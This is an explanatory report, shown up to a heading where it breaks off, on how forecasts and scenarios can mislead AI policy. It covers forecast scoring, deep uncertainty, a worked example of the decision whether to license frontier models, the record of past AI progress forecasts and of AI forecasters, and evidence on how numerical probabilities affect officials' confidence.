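# How forecasts and scenarios can create false confidence in AI governance

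## What forecasts and scenarios are, and how they could mislead AI policy

Governments and AI companies make decisions about AI years before they can see the results, and they use formal methods to look ahead. These methods, called foresight tools, include forecasts, which estimate how likely an event is, as well as scenarios, risk estimates, and simulated futures. Critics argue that foresight tools can make officials more confident than the evidence justifies, so that a government commits itself to a policy that works only if the forecast is right. Defenders answer that officials without such tools still guess about the future, but less accurately.

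The US Congress faces a decision of this kind in December 2026. It has three proposals, one still a discussion draft, for regulating frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

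Suppose an official must advise on whether to license frontier models now, and a forecasting team estimates a 10% chance that an unlicensed model will cause large-scale harm in the next two years. The official cannot tell from that number alone whether to recommend licensing or waiting. The choice also depends on how good the forecasters are and what else the government could do.

### Forecasts, scenarios, risk models and simulations

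A forecast is a statement of how likely an event or value is, usually with a probability or a range. The 10% figure is a forecast, and so is an estimate that the largest training run of 2028 will cost between $5 billion and $20 billion. Forecasters claim to know which outcomes are possible and how likely each one is.

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, with or without a probability. One might describe a world in 2029 in which a single company has a long lead, its models do most of its research, and other governments demand a share of control. The writer claims only that these things could happen together. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman write in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* that scenario planning lets policymakers rehearse hard choices but doesn't show them which futures are more likely. They say crowd forecasting provides probabilities, but for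 questions so narrow that the answers are of little use on their own.

A risk model combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. A simple one for AI-assisted cyberattacks might multiply 200 attempts a year by a 5% success rate and a $4 million average loss to get an expected loss of $40 million a year. If the success rate is really 15%, the expected loss is $120 million. The modeller therefore claims to know which factors matter, how they combine, and roughly how large each one is.

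A simulation plays out a process under set rules, in a computer or with people in the roles. Its designers claim to know the rules, but that does not mean they know what will happen. Joshua Epstein, who builds computer models of societies, observes in *Why Model?* (2008) that plate tectonics explains earthquakes but does not allow anyone to predict when and where the next one will strike. An exercise with human players can also be useful without predicting events. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) credit Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, with exposing the lack of spare capacity in American hospitals. The exercise gave no estimate of how likely such an attack was, and did not need one to expose that shortage.

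Readers are misled when they mistake one kind of output for another, especially a vivid scenario for a forecast. Montgomery and Nelson warn that government agencies encourage this mistake when they commission work on particular scenarios, because those futures then seem more likely than the ones nobody wrote up.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will occur. Overconfidence is being more certain than one's accuracy justifies. For example, an adviser who claims 90% certainty but is right 60% of the time is overconfident. Overconfidence is different from optimism, since a person can also be overconfident that disaster is coming.

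Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments identified the unusually accurate amateurs known as superforecasters, told a conference in June 2026 that good forecasting needs resolution as well as calibration, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026). Resolution is the ability to separate the events that will happen from those that will not. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but can't help a farmer tell which days will be wet.

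### Who uses them in AI policy

RAND, an American policy research institute, and Metaculus, a forecasting platform, developed the scenario method that Agachi and colleagues describe. A team breaks each scenario into signals, turns the signals into questions with checkable answers, and revisits the scenario when an answer is surprising. They have tried it on the question of how AI will change now that agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, are available as desktop products. The UK government has also published AI scenarios. According to Representative Whitesides's office, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill in Congress, would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, to track how far AI systems can develop their own successors.

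In the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé advise policymakers to rely less on probabilities and more on reducing vulnerabilities, limiting the spread of harm and keeping the capacity to adapt. They reason that most of the evidence needed for good estimates does not exist yet.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

That advice rests on an old distinction between risk and uncertainty. Economists trace it to Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, who both wrote about uncertainty in 1921, according to VoxEU's *Acknowledging and pricing macroeconomic uncertainties*. With risk, people can estimate how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be, as an insurer can with 30 years of house-fire records. With uncertainty, they cannot reliably estimate one or both. In the OECD article's AI example, officials may know that a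 model can help with certain cyber tasks but have no sound way to estimate how many more attacks will follow or how severe they will be.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a condition in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. Frontier AI fits each part of this definition. Researchers disagree about whether AI that does AI research will keep speeding up or run short of chips. They assign very different probabilities to the same disaster. Even people who agreed on both could disagree about how many months of delayed medical progress a given reduction in danger is worth.

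The usual way to use a forecast is predict-then-act, which means settling on the forecast first and then choosing the option that is best if it is right. Lempert and Miro, in *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)*, teach that this works well when uncertainties are small but can break down when they are deep. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that under deep uncertainty, predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. RAND blames the predict-then-act mindset for overconfidence among experts. These judgements come from people who develop a rival approach, robust decision making, so they are best read as hypotheses to test.

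### The licensing decision in numbers

To see what could go wrong, suppose the official has three options and two possible futures, and scores the total loss for each option in each future, using invented units. The middle option is a two-year power to halt a dangerous release, which Congress can renew.

| Option | Loss if the models prove dangerous | Loss if they prove harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |
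| Temporary halting power | 40 | 10 |
| License every release | 30 | 30 |

At a 10% chance of danger, doing nothing has an expected loss of 10 (a tenth of 100), compared with 13 for the halting power and 30 for licensing, so an official who follows predict-then-act does nothing. But if the true chance is 25%, the expected losses are 25 for doing nothing, 17.5 for the halting power and 30 for licensing, so the halting power is best. Doing nothing is best below about 14%, licensing is best above about 67%, and the halting power is best in between.

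Regret is how much worse the chosen option does in a given future than the best option for that future. Doing nothing has a regret of 70 if the models prove dangerous, and licensing has a regret of 30 if they prove harmless. The halting power has a regret of 10 either way. It is robust, meaning it does acceptably well across many plausible futures even if it is best in none. It is also reversible, meaning the government can undo or change it later without excessive expense or disruption. Dropping it because the 10% forecast made it look unnecessary would be an example of crowding out. The official could also build in caution with a trigger, an observed or predicted condition that brings a rule into force. For example, a clause could start licensing once a model passes a specified test of hacking skill.

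Error bars would not always help the official. If the forecasters had given a range of 5% to 15%, evenly spread, the average would still be 10% and the calculation would give the same result. A range changes the result only when it shifts the average, as a range of 5% to 45% would. It can also prompt the official to recheck the table's column for the future that the forecasters considered unlikely.

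An official who can reverse a decision also needs less from the forecast. *Valuing predictability* (Millner and Heyen, 2017) gives the example of a relief agency head who makes rough plans as a hurricane approaches and adjusts them as each day's forecast arrives. In the paper's mathematical model, short-range accuracy is often worth more than long-range accuracy, even when changing plans is expensive. This result holds for decision-makers who can still adjust, but nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make it run) once a developer has published them.

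### The charge in four links

The case against foresight tools is a chain, and evidence can test each part of it:

1. The output raises a decision-maker's confidence by more than it improves their accuracy.
2. That confidence changes the choice.
3. The choice is less robust or less reversible than it would have been.
4. The result is worse.

The tool does harm only if all four links hold. If each held in 70% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in about 24% (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The true share could be higher because the links are probably correlated, since a very confident minister is also more likely to act on that confidence. Some links are also easier to test than others. Psychologists can measure confidence in a laboratory, but it is much harder to establish whether a country ended up worse off, because no one can observe what would have happened under the other choice.

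Two well-known errors can contribute to the first link. The illusion of control is expecting more success or influence than the situation allows. Makridakis and co-authors' *Forecasting and uncertainty in the economic and business world* (2009) describes it as a consequence of believing that accurate forecasts are possible. The planning fallacy is underestimating the time or cost of one's own project despite knowing that similar ones overran. For example, a ministry commits it when it expects to staff a licensing office in six months although its last two offices took two years.

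Montgomery and Nelson give a historical example of the whole chain, from scenarios to policy to increased danger, which they take from the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher. In 1960, 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios assumed a surprise attack on the United States, an event Kanwisher considers highly unlikely. On this account, planning for a surprise attack led the United States to put weapons on hair-trigger alert and build a command system for speed, which raised the danger of an accidental launch. The case is suggestive but contestable, because planners had other reasons to fear a surprise attack, such as Pearl Harbor, and the ability to respond quickly may have helped deter one.

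### The unstated forecast

The main reply to the charge is that nobody can avoid making predictions. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) repeats a saying among futurists that every policy is a prediction, and Epstein makes the argument in full. Anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already using a model, with hidden assumptions and untested logic. Others can replicate a model, vary it and compare it with data only if it is explicit. An official who rejects the 10% forecast and does nothing is still acting as if the danger is below some level, which is 14% in the example.

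Such bets are easy to miss in ordinary language. Tetlock told the June conference that experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. In the licensing table, the temporary halting power is the better choice at 20%, and licensing every release is better at 80%. Two officials could therefore agree that something is "a distinct possibility" and still choose different policies.

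The American government's reviews of new AI models involve unstated forecasts. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, recounts how OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners at the government's request, until the administration cleared a broad release in July 2026. Those decisions involved a forecast of how dangerous the model would be in public hands. Senator Gillibrand's office, in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), describes a letter in which five Democratic senators complained that the standards for judging national security risk were opaque. Outsiders cannot check such a forecast without seeing the standards behind it.

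This reply is strong against people who want to do without foresight tools altogether. It is weaker against critics such as Lempert, who also write down their assumptions and run computer models, but across many futures instead of one. Epstein's own reasons for modelling include identifying the range of plausible outcomes and the main uncertainties, which is close to what those critics want. Even a checkable forecast can't always be checked in time to inform a decision. If Congress votes on a licensing bill before 2030, for example, it must do so without knowing whether a prediction about 2030 is right.

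People sometimes keep using forecasts even after checks show they are unreliable. During the Second World War, the economist Kenneth Arrow was a weather officer in the US Army Air Forces, where his job was to verify forecasts rather than make them, according to an interview summary at WW2 Online. Ross Starr's encyclopaedia entry *Arrow, Kenneth Joseph (born 1921)* says Arrow's group had to predict the number of rainy days in combat areas a month ahead. The statisticians tested the forecasts against the historical record, found them no more reliable than that record, and proposed that the army disband the group. Mike Norman Economics' *Why economic forecasting is such a worthless waste of time* (2014) reprints Arrow's recollection of the reply, which was that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good, but "he needs them for planning purposes."

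Both versions of the story rest on memory, and they differ over who asked for the forecasts to stop. If the story is right, the general was not overconfident, so the first link of the chain was missing. The planners needed a number and got it from a forecast, but the historical average would have worked as well and required no staff of forecasters.

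## Checking how accurate forecasts about AI have been

Arrow's group learned that the army's weather forecasts were no use by comparing them with the historical record. An official with a 10% estimate of disaster can likewise compare past AI forecasts with what happened, because forecasters have been answering checkable questions about AI for years. Most of them expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. They have much less of a record on what a particular law would change, which is what officials most need to know.

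### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. For each yes-or-no question, it squares the difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average over all the questions, so 0 is perfect and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A forecaster who gives 60% to something that doesn't happen adds 0.36 to the total before averaging, and one who gives 95% adds about 0.90.

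Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, and three of the events happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% for all ten events | 0.21 |
| Ben | 60% for five events, including the three that happen, and 0% for the rest | 0.12 |
| Carla | 100% for the same five events as Ben, and 0% for the rest | 0.20 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated but can't tell likely events from unlikely ones. Ben is also calibrated and can tell them apart. Carla sorts the events exactly as Ben does, but her overconfidence removes almost all of her advantage over Ana. The score therefore depends on both calibration and resolution. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt for AI forecasters that lists these two components.

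ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, uses an index from 0 to 100 instead. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that a perfect forecaster would get 100 and someone who always answers 50% would get 50. Even the typical superforecaster, among the best human forecasters, gets only 68.9. Someone could get the same score by giving 68.9% to every event that happens and 31.1% to every event that doesn't, for a Brier score of about 0.097. Ordinary people average 62.8, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.138.

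Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Anyone can get a near-perfect score by forecasting every month that Scotland will not declare independence that month. A Brier score therefore means little without a comparison to other people's scores on the same questions, or to the score of a simple rule such as always forecasting the historical rate.

### Leaning one way and claiming too much precision

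The Brier score measures the size of a forecaster's errors but not their direction. Forecasters whose probabilities are too high can get the same score as forecasters whose probabilities are too low, though they need different corrections.

Suppose an analyst makes ten forecasts of benchmark results, each with an 80% range, so about eight of the results should fall inside their ranges. Only six do. If two of the others land above their ranges and two below, the ranges are too narrow and the analyst should widen them. If all four land above, the forecasts are too low and the analyst should shift the ranges up. Widening them instead would hide the error, because more results would fall inside while the midpoints stayed too low.

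In the licensing example, an estimate that is too low could make doing nothing look like the cheapest option when it isn't. A range that is too narrow on both sides would not change the average.

Errors in AI forecasts also tend to be correlated. If models improve faster than forecasters expect, the forecasts for mathematics, coding and revenue will all be too low together. Ten misses in the same direction may come from one mistake about the speed of progress, so they are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than ten unrelated misses would be.

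### How AI forecasts have done

The broadest recent check of AI forecasts is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by the writer Benjamin Todd. He scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Several come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
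|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that models complete 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
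| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that advances the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

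The worst misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave it only a 5% chance of happening that year, according to the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. That 5% forecast would add 0.90 to a forecaster's Brier total.

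Todd's method probably exaggerates slightly how much the forecasts leaned low. He scored them in October, though many were for December, and a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until its deadline, whereas models can pass one that is too low at any time. Todd's own estimate of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out to be too high. Still, timing can't explain a 62-point miss on FrontierMath, and the result on the work-task question, which had already closed, was also above the forecast.

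Other checks have found forecasts more accurate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared a survey's median forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a math benchmark, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were also about right on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. For an official worried about cyberattacks, the Cybench error matters more than the accurate forecasts.

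Researchers' older forecasts of AI progress were not consistently too slow. *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in Asterisk, revisits a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judges that about six years later their overall view of progress looked "just right". Other forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put real progress at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, AI 2027, and later at about 75%.

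Most forecasters in the past two years or so have underestimated the speed of AI progress, but officials cannot correct for this by adjusting every estimate by the same amount.

### When a trend changes speed

Many AI forecasts extend a trend, and the best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

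In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she had joined METR. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019. To extend the trend, a forecaster multiplies the current horizon by two for every doubling period that passes:

- If the horizon doubles every seven months, five hours becomes about 16 hours after one year and 177 hours after three.
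- If it doubles every four months, five hours becomes 40 hours after one year and 2,560 hours after three.

A wrong guess about the speed of progress changes the one-year forecast by a factor of about 2.4 and the three-year forecast by a factor of about 14. Extending a trend works well while the speed is steady. It doesn't require understanding what drives progress, so it gives no warning when the drivers change.

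Trends in AI progress did change in 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In early 2025 Todd could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued at the faster pace.

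Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Within weeks METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. Horizons were also getting harder to measure. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few very long tasks that could distinguish between strong models. A narrow range for next year's horizon deserves suspicion when the current one is so uncertain.

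In November 2026 METR reported another possible change in the pace of AI progress. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, its staff concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. An estimate from one index of test scores was 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but adding models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up.

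Suppose a forecaster expected AI to reach a dangerous level of hacking skill in four years at the old pace. It would take about three years at 1.3 times that pace, two years at twice the pace, and 16 months at three times the pace. These figures assume that the new pace holds. If AI is causing most of the speed-up, better AI could raise the pace again.

Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

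The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) recalculated METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fast growth in a given period could therefore partly reflect AI passing through an easier part of the scale.

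Tests also favour work that a computer can mark. METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI models to be useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extended METR trends with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the trend gives tasks 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than Google's.

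Naam's criticism is compatible with Todd's finding that forecasters underestimated AI progress, because most of Todd's technical questions were about test scores, while Naam's data are about everyday research work. Forecasters can underestimate test scores even if people who read those scores overestimate how useful the models are. An official worried about real attacks needs a forecast of attacks, and a forecast of test scores is only one input to it.

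### AI forecasters

AI systems now match top human forecasters on standard questions about whether something will happen by a given date or what value a number will reach. As recently as 2024, when Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced their test in *ForecastBench*, expert forecasters beat the best language model. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, recall that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

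Cowen was closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction platforms. "Indistinguishable" means only that chance could easily account for the difference, and with few enough questions that would be true of almost anyone compared with a superforecaster.

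Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the superforecasters worked largely alone, although research shows that teams do better. An AI might also be repeating market prices. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also accepts that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts grows less reliable over time.

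Metaculus's tournaments address two of these objections, because people and AI systems face the same questions in the same season and the organisers hide the professionals' forecasts from the bots. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won. According to Metaculus, the bots scored -20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and -1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of -0.26, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

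AI forecasters match human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. But Alexander notes that, like humans, they have underestimated AI progress. An official who replaces a human panel with an AI one may save money but get forecasts with the same bias.

The lower price is still useful. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so officials have tended to buy a single probability. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) argues that this is little help to decision-makers, who also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it less likely. With a cheap AI forecaster, an official could ask 50 follow-up questions in an afternoon. But the answers may not be equally accurate, since *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) found that models' forecasting ability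 varied greatly with the topic and wording of the question.

### What a law would change

Policy depends on conditional questions, such as what would happen if Congress passed a particular law. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on standard questions. Experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement and think AI still trails top superforecasters. A better measurement is due in a few months.

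Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Imagine a licensing law that halves the chance of a major AI incident. Congress is much more likely to pass it if models look dangerous.

| | Dangerous models (20% likely) | Safer models (80% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Congress passes the law | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of an incident without the law | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of an incident with the law | 20% | 2.5% |

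Guaranteeing that the law passes would cut the chance of an incident from 12% to 6%. But a perfect forecaster would say that the chance is about 14% if Congress passes the law and about 7% if it does not, because the law mostly passes in futures that are already dangerous. This conditional forecast misleadingly makes the law appear to double the danger. To decide how to vote, a member of Congress needs a causal forecast, which compares the same future with and without the law.

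Some companies now handle conditions that their customers control separately from other conditions. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, for example, directs customers to a different tool for them. Alexander describes another approach, in which an AI system makes forecasts for many combinations of background conditions and then changes only the policy. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system. No study has yet shown how well this approach works.

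Checking a causal forecast is hard because nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had chosen differently. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) instead uses statistics to study five policy changes, with data from a crowdsourced fact-checking system on the Chinese social network Weibo. The researchers used earlier data to estimate what activity would have been without each change, then asked AI models and 12 people whether the real figure would be higher than that estimate, lower, or within 20% of it.

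This test is closer to the problem an official faces than most forecasting tests are, but its correct answers are estimates. The 40 questions cover only five policy changes, so they are far fewer than 40 independent tests. Someone who answered "increase" every time would also be right 40% of the time.

The official's licensing table already contains causal forecasts, such as the assumption that the temporary halting power cuts the loss from dangerous models from 100 to 40. If the power cut the loss only to 80, it would never be the best option. Doing nothing would be best below a 30% chance of danger, and licensing would be best above it. The official could spend months refining the 10% estimate of danger and still choose badly because nobody had checked how much the halting power reduces the loss.

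### Whether technical skill carries over to politics

A law's effects also depend on how voters, companies and other governments react. In December 2026 Cleo Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argued that people who forecast AI's technical progress well have a worse record on politics, and that politics will increasingly decide how AI goes. ("Alpha" is investors' word for an edge over the market.)

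Nardo's main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots that write notes to themselves, and later agents, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. He wrongly expected a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. Nardo adds that *AI 2027* wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026.

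This is a small sample from one forecaster and his later team, and the categories are loose. Nardo's list of mostly technical successes includes companies shaping what chatbots say about their feelings, which is at least partly cultural, and AI revenue large enough to pay for $100 million training runs, which is economic. In Todd's scoring, forecasters underestimated AI revenue, but most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. That success is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, since "no big change" is usually a safe forecast over 18 months.

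The record of superforecasters is better support. They earned their reputation by forecasting geopolitical events, then did worse than AI experts at forecasting AI progress. Their skill did not carry over from geopolitics to AI, whereas Nardo worries about a failure in the opposite direction.

Professional outlooks on politics and markets have a poor record as well. *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts* (Mouynes, 2026) graded 135 year-ahead outlooks that 15 institutions published over ten years, and a second researcher scored each one independently. Only 16% named the event that later moved markets, and only three forecasts explained how it would affect an investor's portfolio. Naming the decisive event is harder than giving it a fair probability, but the outlooks gave no odds or deadlines, so nobody could calculate Brier scores for them.

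Nardo is right that extending a trend line will not show how Congress would respond to an AI disaster. But the argument goes too far if it means that politics is unpredictable, because superforecasters built their record on political questions with clear wording and close deadlines. Their skill may help predict whether a bill will pass by March, but it is much less useful for predicting how the public will feel about AI in 2030.

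### Checks to make on any AI forecast

An official should first ask a forecasting team for every forecast it has made whose outcome is now known, including the failures, and for the score that a simple rule would have earned on the same questions. Mouynes gives the example of Jiang Xueqin, a lecturer who became famous for predicting the war between the United States and Iran but has made hundreds of other predictions, most of them wrong or unresolved.

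A short track record is weak evidence of how accurate a team's forecasts are. Suppose the team has given a 10% probability to each of 20 past events, and three of them happened. That is 15%, just above the 14% at which the halting power becomes cheaper than doing nothing. But a perfectly calibrated team would see three or more happen about one time in three. The official should take seriously the possibility that events the team puts at 10% happen 15% of the time, without concluding that the team is biased.

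Next, the team should check whether the forecaster's record covers a similar time horizon. A good record on questions that close within three months is weak evidence of accuracy about a danger two years away. If the forecast extends a trend, the team should show the result at a slower and a faster pace, as in the calculation with doubling times of seven and four months.

The type of question matters as much. A good record of forecasting AI test scores does not show that someone can forecast real incidents, and a good record on either does not show that they can forecast what a law would change. If the estimate rests on a political assumption, such as Congress leaving the current rules alone, the official should ask who made that assumption and what their record is on political questions.

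Finally, the official should ask the team for the range as well as the midpoint, how often past results fell inside its ranges, and on which side the others fell. If there were misses on both sides, the team should widen its ranges. If nearly all the misses happened because progress was faster than forecast, as many recent ones did, the official should rerun the licensing table with higher chances of danger.

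## What a numerical probability does to confidence

Even when an official has checked a forecasting team's record, a figure such as 10% in its next estimate may look better founded than it is. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) uses the term "illusions-of-rigor thesis" for the worry that a number makes a guess look scientific. Intelligence agencies have long acted on this worry. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council explained that it avoided numerical ratings because they "would imply more rigor than we intend".

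Avoiding numbers has also misled people. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, gives the example of the 1961 plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who drafted the phrase meant that the odds were poor, but Kennedy thought it meant they were good.

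### How readers respond to numbers

The thesis can mean several things, so Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser split it into three predictions about people who read a probability:

- They will be more willing to back a proposed action, because the evidence for it seems firmer.
- They will give the estimate more weight in either direction, so good odds will look better and bad odds worse.
- They will see less need to gather information before deciding.

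They tested these predictions on 407 national security officials, most of them American officers at about the rank of colonel, and on people recruited online (3,017 across the whole study). Each person read one or more invented cases, such as a plan to rescue hostages in Syria. Some, chosen at random, read the odds as percentages instead of words, with "likely" given as 65% and "very likely" as 80%. Everyone then used a seven-point scale to rate their support for acting and for waiting until they knew more.

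| Group | Change in support for acting when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|
| 208 officials, three cases | -0.10 (could easily be chance) |
| 199 officials, hostage case only | -0.81 |
| 1,458 online respondents, three cases | -0.45 |

None of the three predictions held. Numerical probabilities did not raise support for acting even when the odds were good, and they lowered it most when the odds were middling. In the group of 199 officials, support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. That rise and the fall in support for acting were each about half a standard deviation, a sizeable effect for a change of wording. But the larger group of officials showed no clear fall in support for acting overall. There is therefore strong evidence that numbers did not make officials bolder, but weaker evidence that numbers made them more cautious.

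Friedman and colleagues leave open why people became more cautious. Readers may have used the numbers to calculate the combined odds. In the hostage case, the rescue works only if the hostages are in the building (65%) and the soldiers can then get them out alive (80%), so its chance of success is 52%. The words "likely" and "very likely" don't suggest odds so close to even. Alternatively, people may simply dislike basing a decision on figures, in which case their caution has nothing to do with better reasoning.

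Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to AI officials. First, all readers of the hostage story were told that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. A consultant's report with charts and decimal places may contain no such warning, and could still create an illusion of rigor. Second, acting was the risky choice in these stories, but in the licensing example doing nothing has the largest possible loss. A minister who reads "10%" and decides to wait for more evidence is therefore being cautious only if the harm won't happen in the meantime.

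### How numbers affect the people who produce them

Using numbers did make people's own estimates less accurate. In a second experiment, the same 208 officials and 1,561 online respondents judged 35 statements about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases running from "remote" to "almost certain". The officials who used percentages had Brier scores (average squared errors) 14% worse than those who used phrases. Among online respondents the gap was 11%.

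The cause was excessive certainty. Officials' numerical estimates were on average 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 for the verbal ones, which is like saying 76% instead of 69%. The weakest estimators accounted for most of the effect, and the format made no clear difference among the better half of each group. The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers had to convert phrases into numbers to score them. When they used an earlier study of how people usually interpret the phrases, the gap shrank to 6% for officials and 4% for the online group.

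Precise numbers are useful when they come from skilled forecasters. Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from the tournament that identified the superforecasters to test whether the extra precision made them more accurate. Rounding to three levels, equivalent to low, medium and high, made the average Brier score about 12% worse. For superforecasters, the median loss was about 55%. An official who asks a good team for "low, medium or high" therefore loses much of the information the team could provide.

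### Saying 90% and being right 58% of the time

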